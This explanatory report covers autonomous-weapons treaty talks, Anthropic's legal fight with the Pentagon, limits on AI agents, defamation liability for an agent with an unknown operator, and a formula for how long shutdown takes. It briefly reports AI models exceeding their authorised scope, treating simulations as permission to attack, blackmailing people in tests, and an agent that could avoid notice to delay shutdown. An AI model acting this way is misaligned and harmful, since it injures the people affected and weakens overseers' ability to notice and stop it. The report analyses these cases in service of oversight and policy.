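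Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate rules for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

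Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. In a UN General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations a month earlier. The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in the 1990s, but it wouldn't bind the military powers that stayed out.

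The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that directly target people. This would cover the Kargu-2 if it works as the UN panel described. It wouldn't cover the drones that pilots fly at individual soldiers in Ukraine, and whether it covered the partly automated ones would depend on the wording. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, since the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software.

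### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where no law forbids a use, the company that makes a model can still refuse to allow it. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks. It refused to let the department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

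The department demanded "all lawful use." When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the law applied only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which didn't describe a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in TechRadar's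 *'Illegal and baseless'*). Her order didn't force anyone to use Claude, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built in safety restrictions.

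Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

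Whichever side wins, a company's refusal applies only to its own products. The department can buy from a rival with fewer objections, and searching plate records doesn't require a language model. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of EFF welcomes the California ruling but argues that Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on contract talks between the military and an AI company. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. The appeals court's reasoning makes legislation more urgent, because it gives other suppliers a strong reason not to refuse as Anthropic did.

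### Restrictions on general agents

Companies can also restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, or shelve its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A model that never leaves the company can't help the man find Mara or seek a permit for a property developer. It can still do harm during the company's own work, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

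Testing also needs safeguards. AISI let its agents use the open internet in July but ran its later tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where an attack could not reach anyone. Simulations make the results harder to interpret, because Mythos 5 was inclined to treat a simulation as permission to attack. An explicit rule against contacting outsiders is easy to add but unlikely to be enough, since telling Claude Opus 4 not to blackmail people made the blackmail rarer without stopping it.

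The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could in principle affect what companies do before they release a model. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor could check whether anyone reads the logs of a company's internal agents. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also does little about models that people have already downloaded, or about customers who give an ordinary agent too much access.

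For the permit agent, the property company's own precautions, such as having staff approve each message, matter more than any of this.

### When nobody knows who runs the agent

Suppose an agent publishes a page falsely saying that Mara took a bribe to delay a warehouse permit. Her employer suspends her, and nobody knows who runs the agent. Under American law, she can't sue the software, which isn't a legal person and has no money.

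She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make companies reveal what they know about the operator. The web host or the company that supplied the model may have a name or a payment record. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, courts usually want some evidence for her claim before they order disclosure. The search might lead to a person or to an abandoned account.

If Mara finds the operator, she still has to prove fault. A private person generally has to prove at least carelessness, and somebody who told an agent to be combative and never checked what it published looks careless. But Mara decides planning applications, so a court might treat her as a public official. She would then have to prove that the operator knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the page could say in their defence that they had no view of the claim.

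The host is easier to find, but Section 230, a US law, generally protects it from liability for what other people post. Courts have not settled whether it also protects an AI company when the company's own model wrote the words. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters over a false statement from ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received it hadn't believed it. Mara's employer did believe the page, so her case would be stronger. The AI company could reply that the operator had set the agent up and let it publish.

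| | Can she find them? | Can they stop it? | Will they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Perhaps, with court orders | Yes, if they still control the agent | Perhaps, if she proves fault and they have money |
| Web host | Yes | It can remove the page within minutes | Probably not |
| Model supplier | Yes, if she can tell whose model it is | It can close the account, unless the model runs on the operator's computer | Uncertain |

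American courts are reluctant to order anyone to remove a statement before a judge or jury has found it false. Her quickest remedy is therefore to ask the host to take the page down, but that would not compensate her for the suspension.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't fill the gap, because it doesn't cover damage to reputation and it exempts free software supplied outside a business. It treats software as a product and, for products sold from 9 December 2026, lets people claim from the maker for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving carelessness.

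Stricter liability does little for Mara if she has no one to sue. Requiring hosts and model suppliers to record who is responsible for each agent would help her more. But such records make it harder to stay anonymous, and Mara may depend on anonymity herself. Keeping them sealed until a court asked for them would reduce that risk, though a leak could still expose her.

### Could somebody just switch it off?

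A common reply to worries about AI is that people can switch any computer off. Somebody first has to notice the problem, and then a person with the authority to stop the system has to act in time. The number of harmful actions before it stops is roughly

r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is how many the system takes per hour, t₁ is the time until somebody notices, t₂ the time to reach someone with authority, and t₃ the time to carry out the shutdown.

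If the permit agent sends 60 messages an hour and an employee reads the log once a day, a problem goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. Reaching a manager might take another 3 hours, and closing the agent's account 2 minutes. By then the agent would have sent about 900 messages, and an instant off switch would have prevented only two of them. Limiting the agent to two messages an hour would have cut the total to about 30.

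AISI's test in July shows that the person who notices a problem may not have the authority to stop it. The member of the public who spotted the malicious code couldn't stop the agent. The people running the test could have, but the agent ran until it reached its text limit.

| | Who would notice? | Who has authority? | How fast could they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's address map | People whom agents stop, and their lawyers | ICE, Congress or a court | An Oregon judge restricted arrests after about three months and left the app running |
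| Recommender | Company analysts, perhaps outside researchers | The company, which earns money from the feed | Minutes to switch off, but years to agree that it does harm |
| Drone without a data link | Its operators, if they can see it | Their commander | Perhaps not at all after launch |
| Permit agent | Mara, or an employee who reads the log | A manager at the property company | Hours or days |
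| Agent with an unknown owner | The person it attacks | The operator, or in part a host or model supplier | Anything from minutes to never |

Switching a system off doesn't undo what it has already done, either. Mara's supervisor would still have the complaint, and during AISI's test, accounts that one agent had set up online remained there for others to find. An agent with a reason to avoid being noticed could also lengthen t₁, already the longest delay in the example.

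Mara would often be the first to know that something was wrong, but she has no authority over any of these systems. The companies that supply agents could give her a way to report an agent and keep staff on duty who could suspend its account while they checked the report. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious and would interrupt harmless work, but a task like a permit application can usually wait a day.
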